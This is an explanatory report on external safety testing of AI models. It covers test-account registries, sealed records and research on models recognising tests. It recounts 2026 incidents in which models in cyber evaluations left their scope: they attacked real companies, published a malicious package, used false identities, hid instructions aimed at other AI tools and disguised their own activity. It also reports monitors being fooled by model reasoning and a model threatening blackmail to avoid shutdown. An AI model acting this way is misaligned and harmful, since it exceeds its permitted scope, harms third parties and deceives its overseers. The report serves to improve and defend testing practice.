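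An AI developer with a list of test accounts could identify the testers and give them stricter filters, more attentive moderators or a better version of the model. It could also spoil the test unintentionally by exempting the accounts from bans, which would leave the bans untested. No AI developer is widely known to have rigged a safety test using a list of accounts, but an outsider would have trouble noticing this because treatment already varies between accounts for ordinary reasons.

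Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the gap in Volkswagen's emissions figures by fitting portable measuring equipment to cars and driving them on ordinary roads. An evaluator can make a similar comparison by sending the same requests from registered and unregistered accounts. Suppose a safeguard fails in 6 of 300 requests from registered accounts (2%) and in 21 of 300 from unregistered ones (7%). If both groups had the same failure rate, chance would produce a gap this large only about three times in 1,000. The accounts must match in country, age and subscription, or one of those differences may explain the gap. The evaluator also needs permission for the unregistered accounts, or has to accept the risk of losing them.

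### Who should hold the record

The simplest design is a list that the developer holds. The developer's staff can check an alert against it in a minute and call the tester. To reduce the Volkswagen problem, the developer could show the list only to a small control team, as banks do in their secret tests, and keep it from the people who run the filters. Evaluators would still have to trust the developer to maintain that separation. An auditor who wants to surprise the developer, as GAO did, could not use the list.

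A neutral body could hold the list instead and answer limited queries. Before taking a drastic step, the developer would submit an account name or network address, and the body would reply with a contact or with "no record". Like a "no" from the developer's own control team, "no record" would not prove that the account belonged to an attacker.

The limits on queries keep a developer from identifying most of the testers. In the earlier invented example, a developer's filters flagged 1,200 accounts, 160 of which belonged to testers. If all the testers had registered and the developer could ask about every flagged account, it could identify all 160. With 30 queries on randomly chosen accounts, it would find about four. The body could also require a reason for each query and tell the evaluator about it. The evaluator would then report any later results from that account separately, because the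 developer would already know it was being used for a test.

A neutral body would need money and staff who answer at night. It would also have to vet the people who register, since attackers would otherwise register too, and protect the list from theft.

With a sealed record, the tester keeps the details secret from everyone but can later prove that they were recorded before the test. This takes almost no effort, and no trusted body has to hold the plan. But a sealed record cannot prevent a false alarm, because the developer has nothing to consult when an alert arrives.

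| Design | Who can identify the test while it runs | Help with a false alarm | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's list | The developer | Within minutes | The developer can treat the test differently |
| Neutral body's list | The body, and the developer after a query | Within hours, if someone is on duty | Cost, vetting and the danger of theft |
| Sealed record | Only the tester | None until the tester opens it | Comes too late to prevent a ban or a police report |

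An evaluator could seal the full record and give a neutral body only the account names and an emergency number.

### How to seal a record

The tester first saves the finished record as a file, *m*, and makes no further changes to it. A computer then generates a long random value, *r*, and joins it to the front of the file. A hash function, *H*, turns the result into a short string called a hash:

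*c* = *H*(*r* ‖ *m*)

The symbol ‖ joins *r* and *m* end to end. With SHA-256, a common hash function, *c* is always 64 characters long in its usual written form. Changing even one space in the record gives a completely different *c*. Anyone who has *r* and *m* can calculate *c* at once, but nobody knows a practical way to recover the record from *c* or to find another record that gives the same *c*.

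Before the test, the tester sends *c* to a timestamping service, which adds the date and time and signs the result. The service never sees the record, so it cannot leak the plan. After the test, the tester gives the developer *r*, *m* and the signed timestamp. The developer repeats the calculation, compares the answer with *c* and checks the signature. If everything matches and the timestamp is earlier than the first test request, the record existed before the test and nobody has altered it since.

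The random value prevents anyone from guessing the record behind a hash. Suppose a record contained only the evaluator, the model, the start date and the length of the test. With 200 possible evaluators, 50 models, 365 dates and 60 lengths, there would be 219 million possible records. A computer that tries ten million a second could hash them all in 22 seconds and find the match. Adding a 256-bit random value gives each of those records about 10⁷⁷ possible versions, which is too many to search.

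Anthropic already uses hashes in this way for flaws that its models find in other people's software. On November 2, 2026, its public ledger held 7,349 entries, each with a hash of one finding's details. Anthropic reveals the project and type of flaw only when the disclosure period closes, and readers can then check the published details against the hash. The ledger's dates come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day it calculated or first listed the hash. This is probably good enough for a list of software flaws, but a tester accused of a crime would want a date from somebody else.

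A sealed record proves prior planning but not good faith. A criminal can seal a plan that describes an attack as research and open it only if caught. A more careful criminal could seal 100 plans and open whichever one fits the evidence. Publishing every hash under the tester's name would make this harder, because people could ask about the 99 that stayed sealed. Anthropic's ledger has a useful rule that a withdrawn entry keeps its hash and date. But a public hash also reveals that the tester is planning something, so a tester who wants the test to be a surprise might publish hashes on a fixed schedule, including some dummies to open later.

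The developer still has to compare the opened record with its logs. If the plan permits attacks on 20 machines but the logs include an attack on a hospital, the developer can use the sealed record only to confirm that the tester broke their own rules.

### When the model recognises the test

The model may work out from the conversation that it is in a test, whoever holds the record. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models a mixture of 413 test transcripts and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. Each model's score was the probability that it would rate a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each of the three closed model families scored highest in its family. The best of the 12 was Claude Opus 4.6, which has since had several successors.

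These scores probably overstate what models detect unprompted, because the researchers asked them directly. The scores might also be too low if models hid what they detected, which Li and colleagues did not test for. The method also affected the scores. For example, every model rated transcripts by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use, so a study that drew its real conversations from a different mixture of models could rank the same models differently.

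Because tests are rare, even a model that is good at spotting them would be wrong most of the times it suspected one. Suppose a model spots 80% of tests and mistakes 20% of real conversations for tests. Among 100,000 conversations that include 100 tests, it would suspect 80 tests and 19,980 real conversations. If it behaved well only when suspicious, it would behave well in 80% of tests but only 20% of real conversations, so an evaluator would greatly overestimate how well it behaves in real use.

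A model's written reasoning does not reliably show whether it has recognised a test. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied six models with public weights. They built a detector from differences in each model's internal activity across 16 pairs of prompts, where one prompt in each pair announced a real user and the other an AI evaluator. The detector separated other test prompts from real ones with a score above 0.7 in each model's best layer, yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign that it had noticed a test. The detector's reading for a prompt also barely predicted whether the model would mention a test. Either models recognise tests without mentioning them, or the detector partly measures something else, such as the style of the prompt.

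It is less clear whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies that link stated awareness of being tested with more refusals and inflated safety scores. That link could arise because an obviously dangerous request both looks like a test and deserves a refusal, so researchers have tried changing this awareness directly. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews one study in which adding or removing reasoning about being tested changed how often models took covert actions, and another in which it had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) also found only a weak connection between detecting a test and behaving differently, although it examined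 behaviour in depth in just one model.

Anthropic tried suppressing Claude Opus 4.6's internal signs of awareness that it was being tested. In a passage quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, the company reports that this modestly increased some bad behaviour, especially cooperation with misuse, and had limited effects elsewhere. It offers two explanations. The model may behave worse in real use than in tests, or wondering whether it is being tested may be part of how it recognises misuse, in which case it would also wonder this when dealing with a real criminal.

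The problem has become more pressing with recent models. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 stated its awareness of being tested significantly more often than earlier models, and says that Claude Mythos 5 does not always state this awareness. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, but lists evaluation awareness among the limits on its alignment results. Apollo Research, which had early access to Astra, concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests "do not provide substantial evidence" about the model's alignment either way, according to Transformer.

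Volkswagen's engineers wrote software to recognise a test, but a model may learn to recognise one without anyone intending it, so an honest developer can have the same problem. Evaluators can at least avoid revealing the test through the details they register. An account called "eval-01", as in the sample record, is convenient for staff but unwise if the software passes account names to the model.

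### Naming an invented target

The same difficulty affects the names of invented companies and websites, because the safest names are the easiest to recognise as fake. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes technical standards for the internet, has set aside domain endings that nobody can register, including .example, .test and .invalid. It has also reserved example.com, but that address hosts a real web page, so a name such as freight.example is a better target for a model to attack.

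The IPv4 addresses reserved for documentation run from 192.0.2.0 to 192.0.2.255, from 198.51.100.0 to 198.51.100.255 and from 203.0.113.0 to 203.0.113.255. Those reserved in IPv6 include addresses that begin with 2001:db8. Public networks should not carry traffic to these addresses, so a model that gets out of its simulation and attacks 192.0.2.7 should reach nothing. Many simulations use private addresses such as 10.0.0.7, but after a configuration mistake the model could reach a real server at that address in the tester's own office. For invented people, US telephone numbers from 555-0100 to 555-0199 serve the same purpose as the documentation addresses. The sample record uses them for this reason, but a real record must list emergency numbers that work.

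A model has probably read many manuals that use .example for fictional domains, so a more plausible name may better show how it would treat a real company. However, someone may already be using that name. *Addressing Recent Incidents*, by the security-testing company Irregular, explains that the company normally checks invented names against existing companies and websites, but it missed a little-known domain that matched one of its invented targets, and models attacked the real site.

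A proper check would cover company registers, trade marks, domain names with different endings, and accounts on sites such as GitHub. It should include near matches, so a tester who invents a company with "Harbour" in its name should also look up "Harbor". Irregular now recommends checking again before each run, because people register new domains all the time. Irregular runs thousands of simulations and typically has 48 to 72 hours to finish an evaluation, so software would have to do most of the checking.

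A safer way to get a plausible name is to buy the domain. The tester can then point it at a server that only records visits and raises an alarm, so a model that leaves the simulation will reach the tester's machine. The simulated network should still block the open internet, because owning one domain does not stop a model from reaching others. The tester also has to keep renewing the domain for as long as anyone might reuse the test, because if the registration lapses, a stranger can buy the name and the next model to run the test may attack the stranger's systems.

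## When developer and tester expect different things of the same test

A test can attack third parties even when the evaluator has permission, a written scope and a complete record of its accounts. In July 2026, developers discovered that this had happened in tests built by Irregular, which tests unreleased models for several of them. The models were told they were in a closed simulation, but it was connected to the internet. Within days, UK AISI found a different problem in one of its own tests. It had deliberately given models internet access but had not specified what they could use it for.

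### The closed network that was open

The Irregular tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model had to find a hidden piece of information, the flag, in a fictional scenario. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company's prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation and had no internet access, but machines that Claude used during the exercises were connected to the internet.

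After OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face during one of its tests, Anthropic looked for such cases in 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. It found three incidents across six runs. In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose domain matched the name of the fictional target. It took credentials and got into a database containing several hundred rows of live data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of Python software, and 15 outside systems ran it. In the sixth, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the company was real.

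Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth incident, which brought the total to seven runs. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January, about half a year before anyone noticed that models were reaching real systems from these tests. The first review had missed a set of transcripts, and Anthropic noticed the gap only while gathering material for METR. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts, and found no other case as serious.

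The attacks were easy to miss because they were rare. They occurred in six of 141,006 runs, so a random sample of 1,000 transcripts would have had a 4% chance of including any of them, and a random sample of one in ten would have had a 47% chance. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company had monitored some high-risk evaluations live but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

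Irregular reports that the attacks occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually hundreds of steps into a run. That rate may include runs without an open connection, in which case the rate among connected runs was higher. Irregular's logs are also full of attacks by design, so an ordinary security monitor flags most of what a model is supposed to do.

### The same fault at other developers

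OpenAI's models were given the same invented target. OpenAI says the models' instructions also ruled out internet access, but one model reached the real website with the matching domain and exploited what appeared to be a basic weakness. It then found and used credentials to operate the site. When OpenAI published this in August, Irregular's audit was still under way and had found no effects beyond the site's own data.

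Less is public about other developers. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* mentions a Meta model that hacked a real company during a safety test, and cites the outlet's earlier reporting of "three breaches, three labs, one vendor". Irregular says the matching name affected "a few" of its customers but does not name them, so the role of other developers, such as Google, is unclear.

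The Next Web concludes that the fault lay in the supply of evaluations rather than in separate failures of the models. It is right that one wrong setting can affect all the developers who buy tests from the same firm, so a quick warning from one of them can also protect the rest.

### Two accounts of the misunderstanding

Anthropic attributes the open connection to a "misunderstanding" between itself and Irregular, and elsewhere to a "misconfiguration". These are different faults. If both companies wanted a closed network and someone chose the wrong setting, checking the network would have revealed the mistake, but if Irregular thought Anthropic wanted internet access, its engineers could have found the network open and seen nothing wrong. Neither company explains in its published account what each believed about internet access.

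Irregular says internet access was available unintentionally, which is consistent with a configuration error. But it also plans a clearer process for agreeing on each test's setup "to prevent future misunderstandings", and argues that realistic tests sometimes need controlled internet access. Anthropic wrote in its prompt that the network was closed, Irregular built the network, and apparently nobody checked the prompt against the network.

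The companies also describe the extent of the problem differently. Irregular traces it to a single evaluation scenario and says all the disclosures after 30 July concern the same underlying issue, but Anthropic's first three incidents involved three different fictional scenarios. The accounts may differ because several scenarios shared the faulty network setting and Irregular was writing mostly about the one with the matching domain.

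For that scenario, Irregular says the instructions gave the target's name and internal addresses, and nothing told the models to attack the outside domain. Anthropic says its prompts neither stated which systems were in scope nor limited where Claude could look. Both statements can be true. A model that has its target's addresses but can't reach the target there may look elsewhere unless the instructions forbid it.

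They disagree most sharply about what the attacks show about the models. Irregular sees nothing particularly notable in any model's behaviour, because the site was poorly protected and most leading models could have broken into it. In July, Anthropic likewise called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. It withdrew much of that assessment in September, after testing whether Mythos 5 could have recognised that it should not attack.

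In one experiment, Anthropic showed the output of each command from the Mythos 5 run, one at a time, to fresh copies of the model. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be evidence of a real system. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly labelled incoming evidence as real in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. Anthropic concluded that the model had read the evidence with a bias towards carrying on, and that the model was reckless. This conclusion is more credible because Anthropic had no obvious reason to prefer it to a more flattering one. The company still believes that none of the incidents would have happened on a properly closed network.

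### UK AISI's open internet access

UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a comparison of two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. Seven models attempted the challenge in 122 runs. UK AISI gave the models internet access so they could download tools and work under conditions closer to a human attacker's. It also switched off the developers' cyber filters.

OpenAI says the prompt named the networks in scope and several systems out of scope. The models had permission to attack only the simulated networks, but the prompt did not tell them how they could use the open internet or forbid social engineering (tricking people into helping with an attack). UK AISI explains that it had not been clear that models whose training was meant to make them behave well needed such instructions.

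Between 25 and 28 July, models took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The gap between Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is large, but the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge. It also left accounts and files that later agents found and used. Most of the actions came from one long effort by a single agent, so it would be wrong to infer that Mythos 5 would do the same in a fifth of similar tests.

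That agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It created false identities to persuade a maintainer to approve the code, sent harmful files to real people and hid instructions meant for other people's AI coding tools. When someone publicly questioned the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. A human maintainer rejected the change. GPT-5.6 Sol used an access token that another developer's agent had left in public, and set up a server that exposed attack code to the internet, though the setup did not work.

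UK AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it. Its technical report, from which the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduces a diagram, adds that a suspicious outsider tested the malicious code in an isolated environment and the agent briefly gained access to that environment. Willison found the attacks "entirely unsurprising", given open internet access and no filters.

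UK AISI had some warning. On 21 July, a week before the alert, it published a finding that models cheated in all its cyber capability evaluations. It acknowledges that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough.

Faulty instructions made the task harder in some runs by leading the agent to believe no solution existed within the scope. A model that has to choose between failing and leaving the scope has more reason to leave it. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed, so an impossible task cannot be the whole explanation.

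The two cases also differ in what the models knew about whether they were dealing with real people. UK AISI cannot yet say when its agents understood that they were. In the Irregular tests, the prompt gave the models a false reason to think that they were not. Stating clearly what the internet was for would have addressed UK AISI's omission, but Irregular's network needed to be closed.

### From detection to notice

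| Date in 2026 | Irregular's tests | UK AISI's test |
|---|---|---|
| 23 July | Anthropic starts its review and stops all its cyber evaluations | |
| 24 July | Anthropic identifies three incidents | |
| 25 July | | The unsanctioned activity begins |
| 27 July | Anthropic notifies Irregular and contacts the three affected organisations, reaching two | |
| 28 July | | UK AISI detects unusual data transfers and stops the test within about an hour |
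| 29 July | Irregular notifies OpenAI | |
| 30 July | Anthropic publishes its first account | |
| 3 August | | UK AISI notifies OpenAI |
| 4 August | OpenAI publishes its account | UK AISI and OpenAI publish their accounts |
| August | Anthropic finds the January incident | |
| 9 September | Anthropic publishes the January incident | |

UK AISI stopped the test quickly after receiving an alert, but the alert came three days after the activity began. General security monitoring produced the alert, because nobody had built real-time monitoring for that evaluation. UK AISI also disabled internal access to its most capable models and isolated the machines involved. Before publishing, it notified GitHub and contacted other affected parties, but its public summary gives no dates for these contacts or for its notice to Anthropic.

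Organisations were slower to inform each other. Anthropic stopped its own cyber evaluations on Thursday 23 July but did not tell Irregular until Monday 27 July. OpenAI heard on 29 July. Irregular may have kept using its environment for other developers in the meantime, although it says it had resolved the problem before Anthropic's announcement on 30 July. In UK AISI's case, OpenAI heard after six days, about one day before everyone else.

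Some delay is understandable because investigators had to work out which model had done what, but an evaluator can send a short provisional notice before knowing that. It could tell each developer that their model may have acted outside the test's scope, that the test has stopped and that details will follow. The developer could then warn other evaluators running the same model with the same filters off.

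Such a warning might have reached UK AISI in time, because Anthropic had stopped its cyber evaluations two days before UK AISI began running Mythos 5 with open internet access. Anthropic's published timeline lists notices only to Irregular and the affected organisations. UK AISI might have gone ahead anyway, since it had allowed internet access intentionally, but it would have had a reason to watch more closely.

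The affected organisations were in the weakest position. The two that Anthropic reached had not noticed the attacks, so they could have learned of them only from the companies responsible. *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026) quotes Irregular's response at the time, a post on X calling for "closer cooperation across the AI ecosystem". Irregular delayed its detailed account until its customers had made their own statements. The delay was considerate towards the customers, but it made anyone trying to repair a similar test wait longer for the details.

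### Who held the transcripts

A transcript records what a model wrote and did during a run, so whoever holds it can investigate without asking anyone else. Anthropic held transcripts of Claude's runs in Irregular's tests and could search them as soon as it decided to. OpenAI based its account of the Irregular case on the firm's investigation, which suggests that OpenAI had less evidence of its own.

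UK AISI ran its test on its own systems and reviewed all 122 runs itself. OpenAI's description of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions relies on UK AISI's findings. By September Anthropic also planned to assess the Mythos 5 transcripts, which it would have to get from UK AISI. If a developer has agreed not to log a test, the evaluator may hold the only full copy of the transcripts.

METR, as an outside reviewer, had to negotiate for access. Its agreement with Anthropic covers the four incidents in Irregular's tests, includes transcripts from outside the incident period, and permits Anthropic's employees to share confidential information. Anthropic has published the transcript of the PyPI attack, but in July it withheld the others to protect the affected organisations. Irregular recommends that companies set up a framework in advance for sharing such evidence. One paragraph in a contract could settle most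 of this by stating who keeps the transcripts, for how long, and how soon after an incident the other side can see them.

### What the organisations have changed

Anthropic's halt and restart of external cyber evaluations is the clearest completed step. Reuters reported on 31 August that the evaluations had resumed after a pause of "several weeks". When it restarted them, Anthropic introduced new rules for every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards, requiring a closed network by default, an explicit scope and live monitoring. Anthropic also built a monitor for its own evaluations that blocks attempts to escape and alerts a person.

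| Reform | Latest known position |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's halt and restart of external cyber evaluations | Completed by 31 August |
| Anthropic's rules for evaluators | In use since the restart; Anthropic plans to refine them |
| UK AISI's network controls and live monitoring | Promised on 4 August; on 1 October UK AISI reported security changes made and work remaining |
| UK AISI's study of why Mythos 5 acted as it did | Published on 23 October |
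| OpenAI's review of third-party testing | Announced on 4 August for "the coming weeks" |
| Irregular's white paper on safe cyber evaluations | Planned, with OpenAI taking part |
| METR's review of the Anthropic incidents | Eight-week agreement, signed by 9 September and open to extension; no findings appear to be public |
| METR's review of the UK AISI incident | Planned; UK AISI and METR were still settling its scope in early August |

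OpenAI said its review would cover how it identifies risky evaluations, agrees on scope, and handles requests for internet access or lowered safeguards, as well as monitoring and notification. These topics closely match what went wrong. UK AISI already used fine-grained network controls in its other evaluations, so part of its reform is ending an exception. It also published its views on technical best practice for developers in a 12 October post.

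METR (2026) also checked its own evaluations and reported on 31 August that an initial scan had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. Initial scans warrant some caution, since Anthropic's first one missed a set of transcripts.

Developers cannot rely on newer models to behave better. In Anthropic's simulated version of an unsolvable task, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer Claude models. The newer models took such actions only after correctly stating that they were in a simulation. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether better training or evaluation awareness explains the improvement. In UK AISI's simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software suppliers more often than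 the company's earlier models.

### A checklist to complete before the test

Developers and evaluators could have prevented much of this by checking a few facts before each test. The checklist below is a proposal based on these failures and Anthropic's rules for evaluators. For each fact, one person states it in writing and another checks it in practice. Ideally, the checker works for the other organisation, because two colleagues may share the same misunderstanding.

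| Line | Fact to establish | Who asserts it | Who checks it | By what observation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | The test machines can reach only the listed systems | The evaluator's engineer | The developer's engineer | Requests to an outside server fail, and the server receives nothing |
| Scope | The prompt states permitted targets and actions, and the task is solvable within them | The evaluator's test designer | A specialist chosen by the developer | The specialist finds the flag without leaving the scope |
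| Credentials | Every key and password opens only test systems | The evaluator's lead tester | The developer's security staff | They log in with each one and list what it opens |
| Safeguards | The agreed filters, and no others, are off for the named accounts | The developer's account manager | The evaluator's lead tester | A harmless trigger phrase is blocked or allowed as agreed |
| Monitoring | A live monitor can block an action outside the scope | The evaluator's security staff | The developer's security staff | They stage a harmless violation and time the response |
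| Stopping | A duty officer can end every run, and the model can end its own | The evaluator's duty officer | The developer's contact | Both methods stop a practice run, and its traffic ceases |
| Notification | The emergency contacts answer and can act | Each side, for its own contacts | The other side | A practice call outside office hours reaches someone with authority |

Anthropic now wants scope instructions phrased as orders, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims that the model has no access. If someone leaves the network open by mistake, the order still applies, but a claim of no access would be false and could lead the model to misread what it finds.

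Even a well-worded instruction can lose its effect as a run goes on. Anthropic replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with a reminder to stay within scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when it had just read the reminder, but only 40% of the time when the reminder came three model turns earlier. The original runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, so an instruction at the start of the prompt is weak protection for the rest of the run. An evaluator could repeat the reminder throughout, but should rely mainly on network controls.

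The credentials line has to include any passwords planted in the simulation. Mythos 5 reached the real internet with credentials it found inside the exercise, and apparently nobody had tested them beforehand. The evaluator's keys need protection too. METR disclosed that attackers stole one of its API keys for public models in March 2026, although it believes they accessed no sensitive information.

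Anthropic's tests suggest that its released cyber filters would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. But the filters would also have blocked the exercises almost at once, because the prompts described a cyberattack. The evaluator therefore has to switch the filters off and rely on a monitor that is given the test's scope and can tell an attack on a test machine from an attack on a system outside the test.

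That monitor should not depend on the model's explanation of its actions. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, in which the model insisted that everything was simulated. It flagged about half when the reasoning was removed. The staged violation should therefore include a written excuse, such as a claim that the target is part of the game, to test whether the monitor still blocks the action.

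It is easy to forget to give the model a way to stop. In the January incident, the early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. A command that ends the run and calls a person takes little work to add. The evaluator should also tell the model that using the command won't count as misconduct, or at least make sure the scoring doesn't penalise the model for stopping at a boundary.

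### The network line in full

The invented non-profit from the earlier examples is about to test a model that will start on one machine and have 20 others as targets. Its engineer first writes down the fact to check: "From 09:00 on 4 January, these 21 machines can reach one another and the model's API, and nothing else." This is better than "no internet access", which some people might take to allow software downloads.

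The developer's engineer then gets access to the finished network, with the same permissions and tools that the model will have. Checking a diagram or an earlier version could miss a mistake in the finished machines. The non-profit also rents a small server elsewhere on the internet, gives it a domain name and records every request that reaches it, including lookups of that name.

The checker makes 84 attempts to contact the outside server, trying four routes from each of the 21 machines: the server's domain name, its IPv4 address, its IPv6 address and the relay that carries requests to the model's API. Testing only the starting machine would leave out the 20 that the model is supposed to break into, any of which could give it a way out. In Anthropic's cases, the live connection was on machines that Claude accessed during the exercise.

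All 84 attempts should fail, and the outside server should record nothing. The checker needs both observations because a request can leave the network even if no answer comes back. For instance, a name lookup may reach the outside server even though the connection that follows fails.

The outside server might also record nothing because it is broken, so the checker sends the same direct requests from an ordinary office computer and makes sure they appear in the server's record. The checker also confirms that the starting machine can reach the targets and get an answer from the model's API. Otherwise, a network that someone had accidentally switched off would pass the check.

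Suppose 83 of the 84 attempts fail, but one request from 192.0.2.14 arrives over IPv6 because the engineer blocked only IPv4. The written statement is then false, and the test doesn't start. After the engineer corrects the setting, the checker repeats all of the attempts, since the correction may have opened something else. Both sign the result, which records the time, the software versions and the outside server's log.

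A passed check applies only to the network as it was at that moment. If software builds new machines for every run, it should repeat the same 84 attempts each time and not start the run if the outside server receives anything. The server should also stay on during the test, but a model that gets out has no reason to connect to it, so the network's record of blocked and permitted connections gives broader coverage.

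This procedure would probably have revealed the open path in Irregular's tests, but it might not find a flaw that nobody knows about, like the one OpenAI's models used to leave their test before reaching Hugging Face. Anthropic therefore asks evaluators to let the model examine the closed environment and then try to escape, under close supervision and ideally inside a second closed environment. The model is instructed to stop and report if it succeeds.

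If a test does need the internet, the engineer has to write a different statement, such as one that allows downloads from five named sites but forbids sending anything to them. The checker downloads a file from each site, which should work. The checker then tries to post a harmless message to each site from a test account and to open a sixth site, both of which should fail. A rule that only allows certain domains would not pass, because a site such as GitHub offers both downloads and public posting.

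The non-profit could instead copy the tools onto a machine inside the closed network, so the model can download them without internet access. This makes the test less realistic, because a real attacker can search the web and contact people. UK AISI wanted that realism, but says it will now require its staff to justify internet access rather than grant it by default.

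## Disputes over access, findings and publication

The developer and the tester may disagree about a test's findings even if the test harmed nobody. Disputes over unannounced tests are mostly about whether the result is valid, while disputes over negotiated tests are more likely to be about what the tester could see and what it may publish.

### Disputed results from unannounced tests

The dispute over GAO's test of four chatbots is probably the best documented in recent years, because the auditors and the developers put their views on record. OpenAI objected that the version of ChatGPT tested was old. Anthropic objected that the test lacked a comparison with what people could already find out, and Google pointed to its usage policy. GAO accepted that its method had some limits, but it had used the same products as the public.

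OpenAI's objection could mean that most customers had already moved to a newer version when GAO ran its test, or only that OpenAI has replaced the version since. The tester and the developer can settle which is true if the tester saves the date of each conversation and the model name on the screen, and the developer publishes a dated list of the versions behind each product. If customers were using the tested version in spring, GAO measured what they got then. Someone has to run the same requests on the current version to find out what customers get now.

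OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's released models in summer 2025. OpenAI published its results with a note that it had since launched GPT-5, which it said was better at resisting misuse. Such a note lets readers accept a result about an older model and treat the improvement as a separate claim that still needs testing. The two companies had agreed to the exercise, but Mezha's *OpenAI та Anthropic провели взаємну оцінку безпеки своїх моделей ШІ* ("OpenAI and Anthropic assessed the safety of each other's AI models") reports that Anthropic had blocked OpenAI's access to its tools earlier the same month over a possible breach of its terms.

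The developer needs the tester's requests to repeat a test, but the tester may not want to share them all in case the developer trains a model on them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that evaluators need privacy as much as developers do, and that without it outsiders can't fully trust the results.

One compromise is for a tester with 400 requests to share 200 with the developer and withhold the rest. Suppose the model fails on 20 requests in each half, and the developer then announces a fix. If failures fall to 2 in the shared half but only to 18 in the withheld half, the developer has mostly blocked the wording it saw. If they fall to 2 in both halves, the developer has probably repaired the weakness itself.

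Arguments about realism are harder to settle. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes one from 2025. Anthropic's researchers had given each model the emails of a fictional user who was having an affair and planned to shut the model down, and Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, replied that it was easy to steer a model into producing a result that would make headlines. Aengus Lynch, who led the study, and his colleagues had removed the model's milder options one at a time. Lynch said he had wanted a shocking demonstration so that people would understand the risk.

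UK AISI criticised many studies of this kind for relying on anecdotes and lacking control conditions. Such a study can show what a model may do under pressure, but it provides little evidence of how often the model would do the same for a customer. Anthropic made a similar distinction about its tests of OpenAI's models, which it described as simulated settings "rather than ordinary use cases", according to VentureBeat.

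In GAO's case, an experiment could test Anthropic's objection. Twenty volunteers would get a chatbot and a search engine, and twenty others would get only the search engine. Both groups would spend 12 hours planning a harmless stand-in for the attack, and experts would score the plans without knowing which group wrote them. If the scores were about the same, the chatbot would have added little. GAO would still be right that the safeguards had failed, because they were meant to refuse such help.

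Shared transcripts would help with another disagreement. One company classed the responses it reviewed as harmless answers, refusals or redirections, but GAO concluded that its investigators had got what they needed. A person planning an attack may need only a few useful answers, so a high share of refusals and harmless answers doesn't show which side is right.

Experts whom neither side employs could grade the transcripts, but they would need whole conversations, because several answers that look harmless separately can together form a plan. Chen, Rabanser and colleagues likewise say in *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation* that evaluators must examine everything an agent did, not just the outcome. The graders would also need the test settings. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic itself now advises evaluators to document their configurations,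 since even a choice between multiple-choice and open questions can change a result.

Google's point about its usage policy is relevant to what the company may do to the tester's account, but a breach of that policy doesn't make a transcript false. A safe harbor could settle how the company may treat the account.

The developer should then publish a reply stating which findings it accepts, which it disputes and what it has changed. OpenAI did part of this after UK AISI's cyber test in summer 2026, when it accepted the findings about its model and described how UK AISI had set up the test. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* proposes reporting principles for developers, governments and independent researchers alike. Following them would make it easier to compare a report with the reply.

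### The pledges of September 2026

In an embedded assessment, an outside evaluator works inside the developer, with access to its internal systems and staff. The evaluator can avoid some of these arguments by looking up the version, the settings and the logs. Inspectors have long worked on site in nuclear power, banking and meat production, but *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) dates the first embedded assessment in AI to March 2026. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses.

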